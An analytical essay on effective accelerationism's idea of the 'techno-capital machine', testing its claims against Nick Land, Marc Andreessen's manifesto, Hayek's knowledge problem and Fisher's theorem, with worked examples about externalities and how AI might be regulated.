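# The Techno-Capital Machine: Effective Accelerationism's Case Against Steering Technology

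## What is the techno-capital machine?

The techno-capital machine, or "technocapital", is effective accelerationism's name for markets and technology seen as one self-reinforcing process that produces growth. Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began online in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and part of which campaigns for caution about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of e/acc want technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible with little regulation. They believe the techno-capital machine finds what is useful better than any planner could, and that people should speed it up without steering it.

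A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users replied by asking what e/acc was. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first newsletter post, published under the name "swarthy", to 31 May and reports that its author distinguished e/acc from effective altruism and from right-wing accelerationism. On 10 July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which lists short propositions on topics from thermodynamics to AI. Forbes magazine revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had also taken up the cause. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to the British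 philosopher Nick Land and lists Land, Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints". Andreessen has since become an official adviser to the White House, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*.

The founders did not set out to write a system. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, an informal transcript of an audio conversation from March 2023, bayeslord says that he and Verdon talked on Twitter at three or four in the morning to perhaps five to twenty people, then put out bare principles because they were too busy to write 50,000-word replies to critics. He adds that this gave critics less to attack. As a result, anyone who wants to test the doctrine first has to assemble the argument from texts whose authors disagree on some large points.

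### Land's runaway process

Land gave "Meltdown" as a talk in the spring of 1994, at a conference called Virtual Futures. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes an audience of academics, artists, hackers and DJs. The text is closer to science fiction than to an academic paper and offers very little evidence, but it does contain a causal story. Land opens by announcing that a "technocapital singularity" has captured the Earth. A singularity here is a point beyond which change feeds on itself too fast for anyone to predict or control. In his account, Renaissance methods of calculation and ocean navigation combine with the spread of buying and selling. Trade and technology then speed each other up, and social order crumbles under the pace. Markets begin to produce intelligence, and politics belatedly "tries to get a grip".

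Land gives a timetable of thresholds at 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The gap halves at every step, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012. The list is useless as a forecast, because he attaches no event or measurement to any of the dates and 2012 passed without a meltdown. But it does show that he had in mind a process whose stages keep shortening, leaving people less and less time to respond.

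In Land's account, nobody is in charge of this process, not even the rich. Investors gain from it only by maximizing profit, and owners who pursue other aims lose ground to owners who don't. Governments fare even worse. Land writes that top-down solutions "always screw up viciously", and he treats attempts at control as obstacles for the process to break through. He sees people in general as an obstacle too, calling man "a problem, drag", and the best-known line of the piece is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

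Tyler's *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, a short scholarly account of Land's view of capitalism, highlights a useful term, "teleonomy", for a system that behaves as if it had a goal, whether or not anyone consciously intends one. Land calls capital a teleonomy, which is reasonable, since evolution fits the same description. Tyler objects that Land then turns an observed tendency into an agent with a will of its own, and leaves labour, law and colonial violence out of the history. The objection seems right, because finding that markets push steadily in some direction doesn't show that an agent is directing them.

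The phrase "techno-capital machine" does not occur in "Meltdown", despite Andreessen's attribution. The essay uses the similar terms "technocapital singularity", "technocapitalist" and "machine runaway". Land may have used the exact words elsewhere, but there is a more recent source. Verdon used the phrase repeatedly in the March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, seven months before the manifesto, and Andreessen used it too when he tried to summarize Land's views. So the idea is Land's, but the wording probably reached the manifesto through e/acc. Replacing "singularity" with "machine" slightly changes the picture, because a machine normally has users, while a singularity happens to people.

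### Capitalism as a form of intelligence

Jezos and bayeslord keep Land's process and try to give it a scientific basis. They start with a premise from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how life began, that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. On this view, kinds of life that grow and use a lot of energy become more probable. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on this premise, since it concerns adaptation and competition, whatever their ultimate cause.

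Jezos and bayeslord describe intelligence as adaptation on a shorter timescale. A species adapts over generations, while an animal that can spot patterns adapts within its own lifetime. People form larger units, such as companies and states, which the two call "meta-organisms". These compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources tend to go to whichever groups are useful to civilization as a whole. Jezos and bayeslord call capitalism "a form of intelligence", an idea they credit to Land in a footnote, because a society that keeps moving money and labour toward whatever works is doing something like thinking, even though no single person in it sees the whole problem.

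Effective accelerationists base their case for competition on Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If a hundred firms all perform equally well, none has an advantage that lets it outgrow the others. If they differ widely, the better ones can grow at the expense of the rest, and the average rises quickly. On this argument, a society that wants to adapt should protect variety, and rules that make everybody behave alike will slow it down. But fitness in Fisher's sense means success in leaving offspring, so the theorem doesn't establish whether the successful variants are good for anybody else.

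Effective accelerationists make several arguments against central control. Regulators use crude models that trace only the first or second round of consequences. The information they receive is incomplete and degrades on its way up the hierarchy. Total surveillance would not fix this, because society is too chaotic for any model a human could understand. Hierarchies are also fragile, because corruption at the top spreads to everything below. And controllers favor uniformity because it makes their job easier, but it reduces the variety that adaptation depends on.

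These are real difficulties, and engineers who design control systems would recognize most of them. However, Jezos and bayeslord claim only that an adaptive system will overtake a static one on "sufficiently long timescales", without saying how long. They also compare a learning market with a fixed controller, so their comparison hardly applies to a regulator who runs trials and revises the rules. They ask for trust where their argument is incomplete, describing e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and hastening its end point, which they call, after Land, the technocapital singularity.

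### The upward spiral

Of the three texts, Andreessen's manifesto focuses most on economics. He names three sources of growth: population, natural resources and technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He also argues that markets are the best way to organize a technological economy, partly because the facts an economy needs are scattered among many people and no central office can collect them. The economist Friedrich Hayek called this the knowledge problem.

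Andreessen then describes the machine as a spiral. It starts with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that people gain by specializing in whatever they give up least to produce and buying the rest from others. As specialization and trade increase, prices fall. Households then have money left over after buying the same things as before, and spending it creates demand for other goods. Human wants are endless, according to Andreessen, so entrepreneurs keep inventing new goods to satisfy them and put more and more people and machines to work. He doesn't explain how this starts the next turn of the spiral, but presumably a larger economy with more kinds of goods leaves room for finer specialization.

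Ideas form a similar loop. The most productive ideas win out, people combine them into better ones, and the results appear as goods that nobody could have made from scratch. Andreessen cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", according to which technological advances speed up further ones. He adds a loop between intelligence and energy, and wants to "drive … both to infinity".

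Andreessen's evidence is that the spiral has continued for hundreds of years, and that by 2019 the world had more jobs, higher wages and higher living standards than ever before. The number of jobs proves little, since population growth would raise it anyway. His case rests on wages and living standards, which have both risen over the long run. Fortune's (2023) report on the manifesto noted that he passes over centuries of market crashes. Crashes are compatible with a long upward trend, but they show that the spiral can reverse for a while, as falling demand leaves workers idle and their lost income reduces demand further. Andreessen doesn't explain why the process recovers or what part governments have played in past recoveries.

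### Whom the process serves

The authors agree to a surprising extent on how the machine works. They disagree about whom it is for.

Andreessen writes, "The techno-capital machine works for us." He argues that a voluntary exchange takes place only if both sides expect to gain. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2 percent of its economic value, which leaves 98 percent to everybody else. In Land's account, by contrast, human welfare has no bearing on where the process goes, and any human features capitalism still has are signs that it has not finished developing.

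*twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a conversation from March 2023, shows how effective accelerationism (e/acc) keeps Land's description of the machine but judges it to be good. Andreessen explains that for Land the machine has its own goals and momentum, nobody can stop it, and mankind has become its slave. Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, offers e/acc's version, in which capitalism "keeps giving" instead of collapsing under its contradictions. "It's actually good", Andreessen says, and Masad replies that this is the "effective" in effective accelerationism.

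Jezos and bayeslord take a different view, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They want intelligence and consciousness to spread to the stars, and they think this will require non-biological minds. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that anyone who takes artificial general intelligence seriously and wants to accelerate it in this way is working for the replacement and extinction of humanity. That goes further than the Notes, which call for moving beyond the human form but not for anyone's death, though they offer existing people little protection.

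The Notes tell readers not to worry that what comes after will be "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but have no inner experience, because conscious minds would outcompete them. Very little supports this claim. The Notes assume that consciousness appears once intelligence becomes complex enough, and they give no reason why experience should help a system win resources. If the claim is wrong, the process could spread through the galaxy and still fail by the Notes' own standard. Like the Notes, an early e/acc text quoted by Studio Dirt expected markets and technology to evolve beyond human understanding. It was more careful than the Notes because it concluded that people should build systems of stewardship so that consciousness, human or not, survives.

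### Five claims and a conclusion

No e/acc author sets the doctrine out as a formal argument, but the pieces fit together as five claims and a conclusion.

1. Markets use more knowledge than any planner can gather.
2. Competition selects better technologies, firms and ideas.
3. The loop between markets and technology feeds itself.
4. Nobody can stop the process.
5. The process serves people.

Therefore, people should not steer it.

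The idea behind the list is that of an optimization process, which is any process, with or without a mind behind it, that keeps moving toward states that score higher on some measure. Evolution is one, and its measure is reproductive success. A market is plausibly another, since firms that earn more tend to grow and firms that lose money close. If the techno-capital machine is an optimization process, the obvious question is what it optimizes.

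Profit is the natural candidate for what the process selects for. It is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and often a good one, as when a bakery makes money because its customers like the bread. The proxy fails where a transaction has an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people outside it that the price doesn't reflect. If the bakery's chimney fills the street with smoke, the harm to the neighbours doesn't appear in its accounts. A competitor with an even dirtier and cheaper oven may then take its customers, so competition favours the more polluting bakery. AI researchers use the word alignment for the match between what a system pursues and what the people it affects want or need. In these terms, to claim that the process serves people is to claim that technocapital is aligned, and the claim that it selects for what is better holds only as far as what is more profitable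 is also better.

The claim that nobody can stop the process is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If it were entirely true, trying to steer technology would be futile, but so would trying to accelerate it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading* reads e/acc as holding that "we may not have much choice in the matter", and bayeslord said in the March conversation that the process is "baked into how the universe operates". Andreessen is much less consistent. He writes that the spiral never ends, but a few lines later he calls for deliberate effort "to ensure" that it continues forever. He complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission, which would be a clear case of people stopping a technology. He closes with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is open and not predetermined. He may ultimately think that people can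 stop the machine but must not do so.

Whether progress is inevitable and whether it is beneficial are separate questions. Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* points out that a person could think progress is inevitable but beneficial only under the right policies, or that it depends on the right policies but will do good wherever it happens. Land accepts that progress is inevitable and denies that it is beneficial, yet he still refuses to steer it. In a later essay, *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he writes, "The process is not to be critiqued. The process is the critique".

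So people with quite different values can agree that the machine shouldn't be steered. Someone who follows Andreessen has a reason to let it run as long as it serves people, and should want to steer it if it stopped doing so. Jezos and bayeslord give their followers no such reason to steer, because they value the growth of intelligence whether or not humans are among those who enjoy it.

### Three grades of steering

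Steering here means deliberate collective choice about which technologies people develop, how fast and under what rules. The mildest form sets general rules that apply to everyone and leave the outcome open, such as liability law or an emissions tax that lets each firm find its own way to cut emissions. A stronger form supports or bans particular technologies, as when a government funds fusion research or outlaws leaded petrol. The strongest is central planning, in which an authority decides what the economy produces, how much and by what methods.

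Nearly all of Andreessen's arguments are against central planning. He accepts that the wealth markets create should pay for basic research, welfare programmes and defence. Fortune found only one mention of regulation in the manifesto, an attack on "regulatory capture" in a list of enemies. He even praises President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, which was a government target for one chosen technology. Yet he also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) describes e/acc's practical programme as deregulation, especially of AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. That programme would mostly remove general rules and bans. The argument that a planning ministry could never set the price of steel gives little reason to oppose a rule that AI companies must test their products.

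The Notes blur degrees of control more openly, moving in a single run of propositions from "changes in regulations" to a Chinese-style surveillance state, as if the objections to one applied equally to the other. In the March conversation, Verdon used his favourite illustration, contrasting China's single national policy on COVID with the United States, where each state set its own policy and could learn from the others' results. He took this as a victory for bottom-up adaptation over top-down control. But every one of those states was steering, so if the example works, it counts against the world government that bayeslord said he feared, and somewhat in favour of fifty legislatures trying fifty different AI laws.

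## Does Hayek's knowledge problem show that AI cannot be steered?

The claim that markets use more knowledge than any planner comes from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who spent years arguing with socialists over whether a central authority could run an economy. Some economists treated this as a problem of calculation, which anyone could solve if they knew what people want and what resources exist. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no one has all those facts. They exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people.

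Hayek accepted planning in general, since everyone who runs a shop or a farm plans. He saw the dispute as whether one authority should plan for everybody or many people should plan separately and adjust to one another. He thought the answer depended on what kind of knowledge matters. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he allowed that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best of this knowledge, though somebody would still have to choose them. But a great deal of useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as a machine that is standing idle this week. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships with no fixed route. A statistician who reports such facts to a ministry has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences, so Hayek concluded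 that the person on the spot should decide.

That person also needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek used tin to explain how little is enough. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a mine closes, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A can manufacturer on another continent sees the higher price and uses less tin, perhaps by switching to another material. That raises demand for the other material, whose users then look for substitutes. The adjustment spreads until tens of thousands of people are saving tin, although nobody ordered them to and hardly any of them know why it became scarce. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches a few dials. He claimed only that they move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

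### Facts that nobody has yet

Hayek went beyond the tin example in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, arguing that competition also uncovers facts nobody has yet found. Nobody would hold a race if they knew who was going to win, and he argued that competition is likewise worth having only because people don't know in advance what it will reveal. Sellers find out which goods people want, and how badly, by offering things and often failing. Much of a person's skill lies in spotting opportunities, which they can't describe to a government agency and may not notice until a price gives them a reason to look. If this is right, a planner who could read every file in the country would still lack much of this knowledge.

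Hayek concluded that nobody can test the theory in the cases where it matters, because an observer would already have to know all the relevant facts to check whether competition had found them. At most, we can verify that societies which rely on competition do better than those which don't, and Hayek thought history had settled this. The comparison is strong evidence against central planning. But it compares whole economic systems, and a society that relies on competition can still have many rules, so it can't establish whether such a society would do better with or without a particular law on AI.

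In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek used a ball game between players of roughly equal skill to show what anyone can predict about a system like this. A spectator who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles could probably predict the winner, but nobody can collect those facts. Someone who knows the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Hayek called this a pattern prediction and thought economists could seldom do better. He concluded that people who want to improve society should provide good conditions for growth, as a gardener does for plants, rather than try to shape the result as a craftsman does.

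Gardeners do quite a lot of steering when they decide what to plant and pull up weeds. The Ideas Letter's *The Race That Never Ends* suggests that Hayek kept both the image of the gardener and his other favourite, of an order that builds itself as polyps build a reef. Effective accelerationists have mostly adopted the image of the reef.

### The argument as e/acc makes it

In his manifesto, Andreessen uses the knowledge problem to argue that central planning is doomed. He writes that all real information is "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer, that the center "knows nothing", and that "centralization will starve you to death".

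Hayek would have agreed about planning, but he thought a central authority could have scientific knowledge. This matters for AI because a regulator might want to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or whether its safeguards survive a determined attack. Specialists can investigate these technical questions by running tests. The customer who uses the model to write emails is closest to the market but has no special insight into either question. The developer may well know more than the government does, which is a reason to make developers disclose what they know.

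*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* bases its version of the argument on control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping machines and processes on course. A controller measures a system, uses a model to predict how it will respond, and then acts on it. Jezos and bayeslord criticize regulators at each of these steps, with complaints including degraded information, crude models and corruption at the top. Their most serious complaint is that society is chaotic, which means that small differences now can grow into large ones later.

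This is a strong argument against choosing a future state of society and trying to drive toward it. But much regulation attempts something easier, keeping a system within limits. The weather is also chaotic, and no meteorologist can say whether a given afternoon next year will be windy, but engineers can still design a roof that will survive almost any storm. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without a model of its air currents by repeatedly measuring the temperature and correcting it. In his 1968 lecture, Hayek explained the order of the market by the same principle, negative feedback.

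A simple model is not always a bad one. The price of tin reduces everything that has happened in the tin trade to a single number, and Hayek admired prices for that simplicity. The price works because it reflects what users of tin need to know. A regulator's model can also be crude and still good enough, as long as it doesn't leave out something important. Corruption and bad information can affect companies too, because they are also hierarchies. A chief executive who hears only good news about a new AI system is in the same position as a minister who hears only good news about the harvest. Markets do have the advantage that a company that makes enough mistakes will eventually go bankrupt, but this may happen only after the damage is done.

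More fundamentally, Jezos and bayeslord judge capitalism by its usefulness to civilization as a whole, whereas Hayek denied that a market order has any overall purpose. In his view, markets let people pursue conflicting aims, and there is no common scale for adding up the results. A follower of Hayek can therefore praise markets for helping people get what they want, but not for following what the Notes call the "will of the universe".

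### What Hayek allowed governments to do

The knowledge problem is close to decisive against central planning, the strongest form of steering. A planner would have to know how urgently every user of every material needs it, and would have to learn this again each time something changed. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek added a difficulty that would remain even if the planner knew all of this. People who agree that there should be a plan usually don't agree on what it is for. He compared them to travellers who commit to a journey together before deciding where to go, and who may all end up somewhere most of them never wanted to visit.

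But in the same book, *The Road to Serfdom*, he accepted bans on certain poisonous substances and limits on working hours, because general rules that apply equally to all producers leave them free to compete. He wrote, "In no system that could be rationally defended would the state just do nothing." He thought competition needed a carefully designed legal framework, and that bad corporate and patent law had destroyed competition in some industries.

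Hayek did not support every regulation, however. He warned in the same chapter that a mixture of planning and competition could work worse than either alone, and he wanted governments to plan only in ways that help competition. He also cared a great deal about the form that rules take. His principle of the Rule of Law requires a government to act by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people know where they stand. He objected to giving officials the discretion to settle each case on its merits.

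This test would fairly easily allow a law that makes every developer of a powerful AI model run the same safety tests and pay for any damage the model does. It would rule out a licensing office that decides separately whether to allow each new model, even if the office approved nearly all of them. But AI changes quickly, and a safety test that suits this year's models may be useless for next year's. Legislators will then be tempted to give officials more discretion, which is what Hayek feared. They could instead rewrite the rules often, but that would make the rules less predictable.

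Bans on particular technologies fall somewhere in between. A government needs much less knowledge to ban one product than to plan an economy, because it only has to establish that the product does serious harm. But a ban also stops people from discovering what the product would have been good for, and this cost is invisible, since nobody can point to the inventions that never happened. With leaded petrol the loss was small, because drivers could use other fuels and everyone knew what petrol was for. With a technology as general as AI it could be enormous. So the knowledge problem gives a good reason to ban narrow uses of AI before banning whole classes of systems, and to be wary of anyone who claims to know what a broad ban would cost. (Subsidies raise the separate question of whether governments can tell which research is promising.)

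### Tin with a harm that has no price

Hayek's tin example works because someone owns the tin. Anyone who wants it has to pay, so the needs of other users show up in the price. But if using the tin harms something that nobody owns, the price need not reflect that harm.

Suppose it costs $100 to smelt a ton of tin, and someone invents a process that costs $90 but releases a gas. The gas does $30 of damage per ton, spread so thinly over a million people that none of them would find it worth suing. The new process saves $10 a ton and does $30 of harm, so society loses $20 on every ton switched to it. But the price of tin falls, so the manufacturer of cans and thousands of others use more of it, and suppliers of substitutes cut back. Everybody adjusts as smoothly as before, but in the wrong direction. The people who breathe the gas are on the spot and may know that something is wrong, but they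 have nothing to sell or withhold, so their knowledge never affects the price.

Hayek understood this, and gave deforestation, certain farming methods, and the smoke and noise of factories as examples. In such cases, he wrote in *The Road to Serfdom*, "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism". He added that this was no reason to suppress competition where it does work.

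One substitute is a tax of $30 on each ton of tin made by the new process. Smelters would then go back to the old method or look for a way to capture the gas. The tax authority would need to know only the size of the harm. It wouldn't need to know anything about cans, because can makers would adjust to the price of tin.

Defenders of e/acc can reply that the authority doesn't know that number either. This is a serious objection. If the true harm were $3 a ton, the $30 tax would end a process that makes society $7 a ton better off. Harms from a new technology are often delayed and hard to trace, and the companies that pay the tax will lobby to lower it, while their rivals may lobby to raise it. But leaving the gas untaxed treats the harm as zero, which is also a guess, and a poor one when there is good evidence of some harm. Hayek said that markets should be compared with the available alternatives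 and not with an unattainable ideal, and regulators should be judged the same way. A government that starts with a rough estimate and corrects it as evidence comes in may do better than one that waits for certainty, though it will sometimes do worse.

The AI harms that matter most here fall on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer although they had no part in the sale. Liability law can make the developer pay for some of this harm, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion releases a system with a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. The owners can lose at most what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $100 million, a hundredth of the expected damage. For the largest risks, then, making companies pay afterwards gives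 them far too little reason to be careful, and it makes more sense to require precautions before release.

### When there is no second trial

Trial and error depends on being able to try again. In Hayek's account, people learn by having their expectations disappointed. A firm misjudges the market and loses money, and it or someone else does better next time. This works very well for most products, including most uses of AI. It fails when a mistake leaves nobody to learn from it, or leaves the survivors unable to change course.

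A small risk of this kind adds up. If each new generation of a technology carried a 1 percent chance of an irrecoverable disaster, a society would have only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred generations. A good early record would not be very reassuring, because the chance of getting through the first ten generations without a disaster would still be about 90 percent. By then people would probably have seen only successes, and they might easily conclude that the technology was safe.

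Andreessen answers that delay kills people too. Patients who die waiting for a cure that AI would have led to can't be brought back either. That is true, so irreversibility alone can't justify caution. However, a society can still speed up after waiting too long, but it can't recover from destroying itself. How much this difference matters depends on how likely the disaster is. If the chance is one in a billion, even a short delay is probably a mistake, and if it is one in ten, a long delay might be worthwhile. The knowledge problem doesn't help to decide between these figures, because it applies to anyone who tries to estimate them, including people who are confident that the risk is negligible.

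### Planned companies and planning by AI

Large parts of a market economy are already planned. Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, answers Andreessen with a thought experiment from Herbert Simon, an economist who studied organizations. A visitor from Mars looks at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor sees mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because nearly everybody works inside an organization where managers give instructions. Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that finding out prices and negotiating contracts costs money, so it is often cheaper to hire people and tell them what to do.

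Hayek has a good reply. Managers can plan because they have market prices to go by. They know what steel costs, what their competitors charge, and whether they are making a profit. He pointed out in 1945 that even a highly mechanized plant relies on the market for its roof tiles and stationery. If the whole economy were a single firm, its managers would have no outside prices to guide them. So the existence of large firms doesn't show that central planning would work. Neither does Munger's preferred alternative, the "cybernetic socialism" that the management theorist Stafford Beer tried to build in Chile. By Munger's account, the CIA and the Chilean military destroyed it, so it was barely tested.

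But the point does change what the knowledge problem implies for AI. A company that trains a very large model usually decides from the top which model to build and how much computing power each team gets, and few companies can afford to train one. Steering the most advanced AI would therefore mostly mean putting a handful of corporate planners under common rules, which is not much like having a ministry decide for thousands of independent users of tin.

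People also dispute whether AI could make central planning possible. Hayek conceded in 1974 that the arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since modern computers could easily do it once somebody had supplied the facts. But the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in a 2012 essay that even with perfect data, the calculation for a whole economy would be forbiddingly large, because the work grows much faster than the number of goods. Better algorithms and faster machines reduce that problem. If AI can also gather the facts, by reading every invoice and watching every warehouse, it is unclear how much of Hayek's objection remains.

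Much of Hayek's argument against central planning still holds, though machine learning weakens his point about skills that people can't put into words, since a system can learn from what people do without anyone explaining it. Machine learning helps much less with facts that don't exist yet, such as what customers would pay for something nobody has offered them. People would also have reasons to mislead the planner. A factory manager can always claim to need more tin, but has a reason not to exaggerate if the factory has to pay for it. If AI makes the economy change faster, the planner also has more to keep up with. And no amount of data can settle whose wants should come first, which was the problem in the example of the travellers.

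The Notes reject control even under total surveillance, because officials would still depend on models that humans can understand. AI systems don't depend on such models, and Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". Effective accelerationists can therefore rely less on this objection the more powerful they expect AI to become. They could argue instead that control invites corruption, since nobody could check a plan that no human understood. That is a good argument, but it is about power rather than knowledge, and it would apply equally to a company that controlled such a system.

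### The religion of the engineers

Andreessen lists Hayek among his patron saints, which the political scientist Henry Farrell finds ironic. Hayek had written scornfully about the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, calling their movement the "religion of the engineers". Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century French utopian, wanted to found a religion of progress with Isaac Newton as its chief saint. According to Farrell (2023) in *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism*, a 21-member "Council of Newton" was to direct the progress of the sciences on behalf of humanity. The movement broke up into feuding sects.

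*The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) argues that Andreessen has revived this religion with markets in place of the state. In both versions, Farrell sees a faith that progress will end present disagreements, a habit of treating critics as enemies of progress, and a small elite that has chosen itself to lead. He returns to the point in *No Exit Opportunities* (American Affairs, 2024) and adds that markets depend on a state that is both powerful and constrained, so nobody can keep markets while getting rid of politics.

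Andreessen's resemblance to Saint-Simon doesn't prove him wrong, and he has an obvious defence. Saint-Simon wanted to put engineers in charge of everybody else, while Andreessen asks governments to leave engineers and their customers alone. Andreessen also says he believes in testing ideas and challenging the authority of experts. Hayek's views don't entirely support Farrell's argument either. Farrell acknowledges, following the political theorist Corey Robin, that Hayek gave rich elites a crucial part in guiding progress, a view that favours the founders of technology companies.

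The criticism is more convincing about prediction. Hayek valued competition because nobody can foresee its results, and he promised only that it would improve the prospects of people whom nobody could name in advance. Andreessen promises a spiral that never ends and descendants who will live in the stars, which someone who takes the knowledge problem seriously has no way of knowing.

Hayek also rejected the idea that technology leaves people no choice. The planners of his day often said that mass production had made competition obsolete and central control inevitable. In *The Road to Serfdom* he called this a myth and attributed the growth of monopolies largely to government policy. His main example was Germany, which had deliberately encouraged cartels since 1878. People later mistook its monopolies for the natural outcome of modern industry.

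## Does competition select better technology?

Hayek's argument is about what competition can discover. Effective accelerationists also claim that competition selects, so better technologies, firms and ideas spread and worse ones disappear. Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine "makes natural selection work for us in the realm of ideas", and he cites evolution as his reason for believing in competition. Jezos and bayeslord go further and derive the benefits of competition from a theorem in genetics.

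### What Fisher proved

In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, the increase in mean fitness, or success in leaving offspring, due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This variance is roughly the part of the differences in fitness that offspring reliably inherit. To calculate it, Fisher estimated how much each gene adds to fitness on average, summed these effects for each individual, and took the variance of the sums across the population.

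The words "due to natural selection" make a great deal of difference. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, splits the total change in mean fitness into two parts:

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb

Here w̄ is mean fitness, p lists how common each gene is, b lists how much each gene adds to fitness, and the prime marks a value after the change. The term b·Δp is the gain from helpful genes becoming more common while their effects stay the same. Fisher's theorem covers only this term. The other term, p′·Δb, is the change in mean fitness that results when the climate, the competitors or the rest of the population alter the genes' effects on fitness, and it can be negative. According to Frank, Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness.

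Fisher expected the surroundings to get worse about as fast as selection improved the population. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, draws attention to a fuller equation that Fisher gave ten pages after the theorem:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C

M is mean fitness, W is the additive genetic variance, D is the deterioration of the environment, and M/C, where C is a constant, allows for crowding. In a passage quoted in *Host–parasite coevolution*, Fisher wrote that he thought much of the deterioration came from the evolution of other species, which he considered probably more important than changes in climate. For example, rabbits become faster, but so do foxes. The total change in fitness is therefore usually close to zero, according to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011).

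Selection can even lower mean fitness. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes a hypothetical population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours. Selfishness spreads, as the theorem predicts, but everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and mean fitness falls. Companies racing their rivals can likewise leave one another worse off.

Jezos and bayeslord tie the change in average fitness to variance but leave out "due to natural selection", so they treat part of the change as all of it. Their wording also counts all the variance, including differences that cannot be inherited. An airline that grows because it happened to buy fuel before a price rise adds to the variance among airlines, but it has no better method to pass on.

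The version of the theorem in the Notes holds in the special case where each type of firm has its own growth rate that never changes. This case is the most favourable to e/acc, so it is a fair test of what the theorem can prove.

### Two makers of cameras

Suppose two companies make internet-connected cameras and start with equal market shares. One pays to keep its cameras secure, and its output grows 10 percent a year. The other skips the security updates, charges less and grows 12 percent a year. Its customers hardly notice the difference, but criminals take over the cameras and use them to attack strangers' websites.

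After 50 years the insecure maker's output has grown by a factor of (1.12/1.10)^50, or about 2.46, relative to its rival's, giving it 2.46/3.46 of the market, about 71 percent. Average growth has risen from 11 percent to 11.4 percent. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) derives a version of Fisher's rule for changes in separate steps, in which the mean rises at each step by the variance divided by the mean. Both growth rates start one percentage point from the average, so the variance is 0.01², or 0.0001. Dividing by the average growth factor of 1.11 gives a rise of about 0.009 percentage points in the first year. Similarly small yearly rises add up to the 0.4-point increase over 50 years.

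Suppose that a secure camera is worth 1 to society and an insecure one only 0.5, after subtracting the damage to strangers. The average value of a camera has then fallen from 0.75 to 0.64, even though selection worked as the theorem predicts. The same arithmetic applies to anything that spreads by copying or selling well, including AI systems.

A defender of e/acc could reply that total value matters more than average value. If the lower price led people to buy that many additional cameras, then from year 39 the insecure maker would produce more value than if it had made secure cameras and grown at 10 percent. But companies often grow by taking customers from each other. If people would have bought the same number of cameras anyway, total value ends up 14 percent lower than if market shares had stayed equal. And if each insecure camera did more harm than good, faster growth would add to the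 losses.

A law that made the insecure maker pay for the damage would change the result. If that maker's growth dropped to 9 percent, the secure maker would hold 61 percent of the market after 50 years, and the average value of a camera would have risen to 0.81. By the standard of the Notes, this market would adapt more slowly, because the smaller gap between the two growth rates reduces the variance, but it would adapt in the right direction.

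So selection raises fitness, but fitness improves welfare only under the right rules. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) compares markets with biological ecosystems as ways of solving problems. One large difference is the role of force. A fox gains by eating the rabbit, but the law forbids a company to rob its customers, so it has to offer them something they want. Laws on property, contracts and fraud therefore produce much of the benefit that e/acc credits to selection. When those laws leave a gap, as with the hijacked cameras, competition rewards whoever exploits it.

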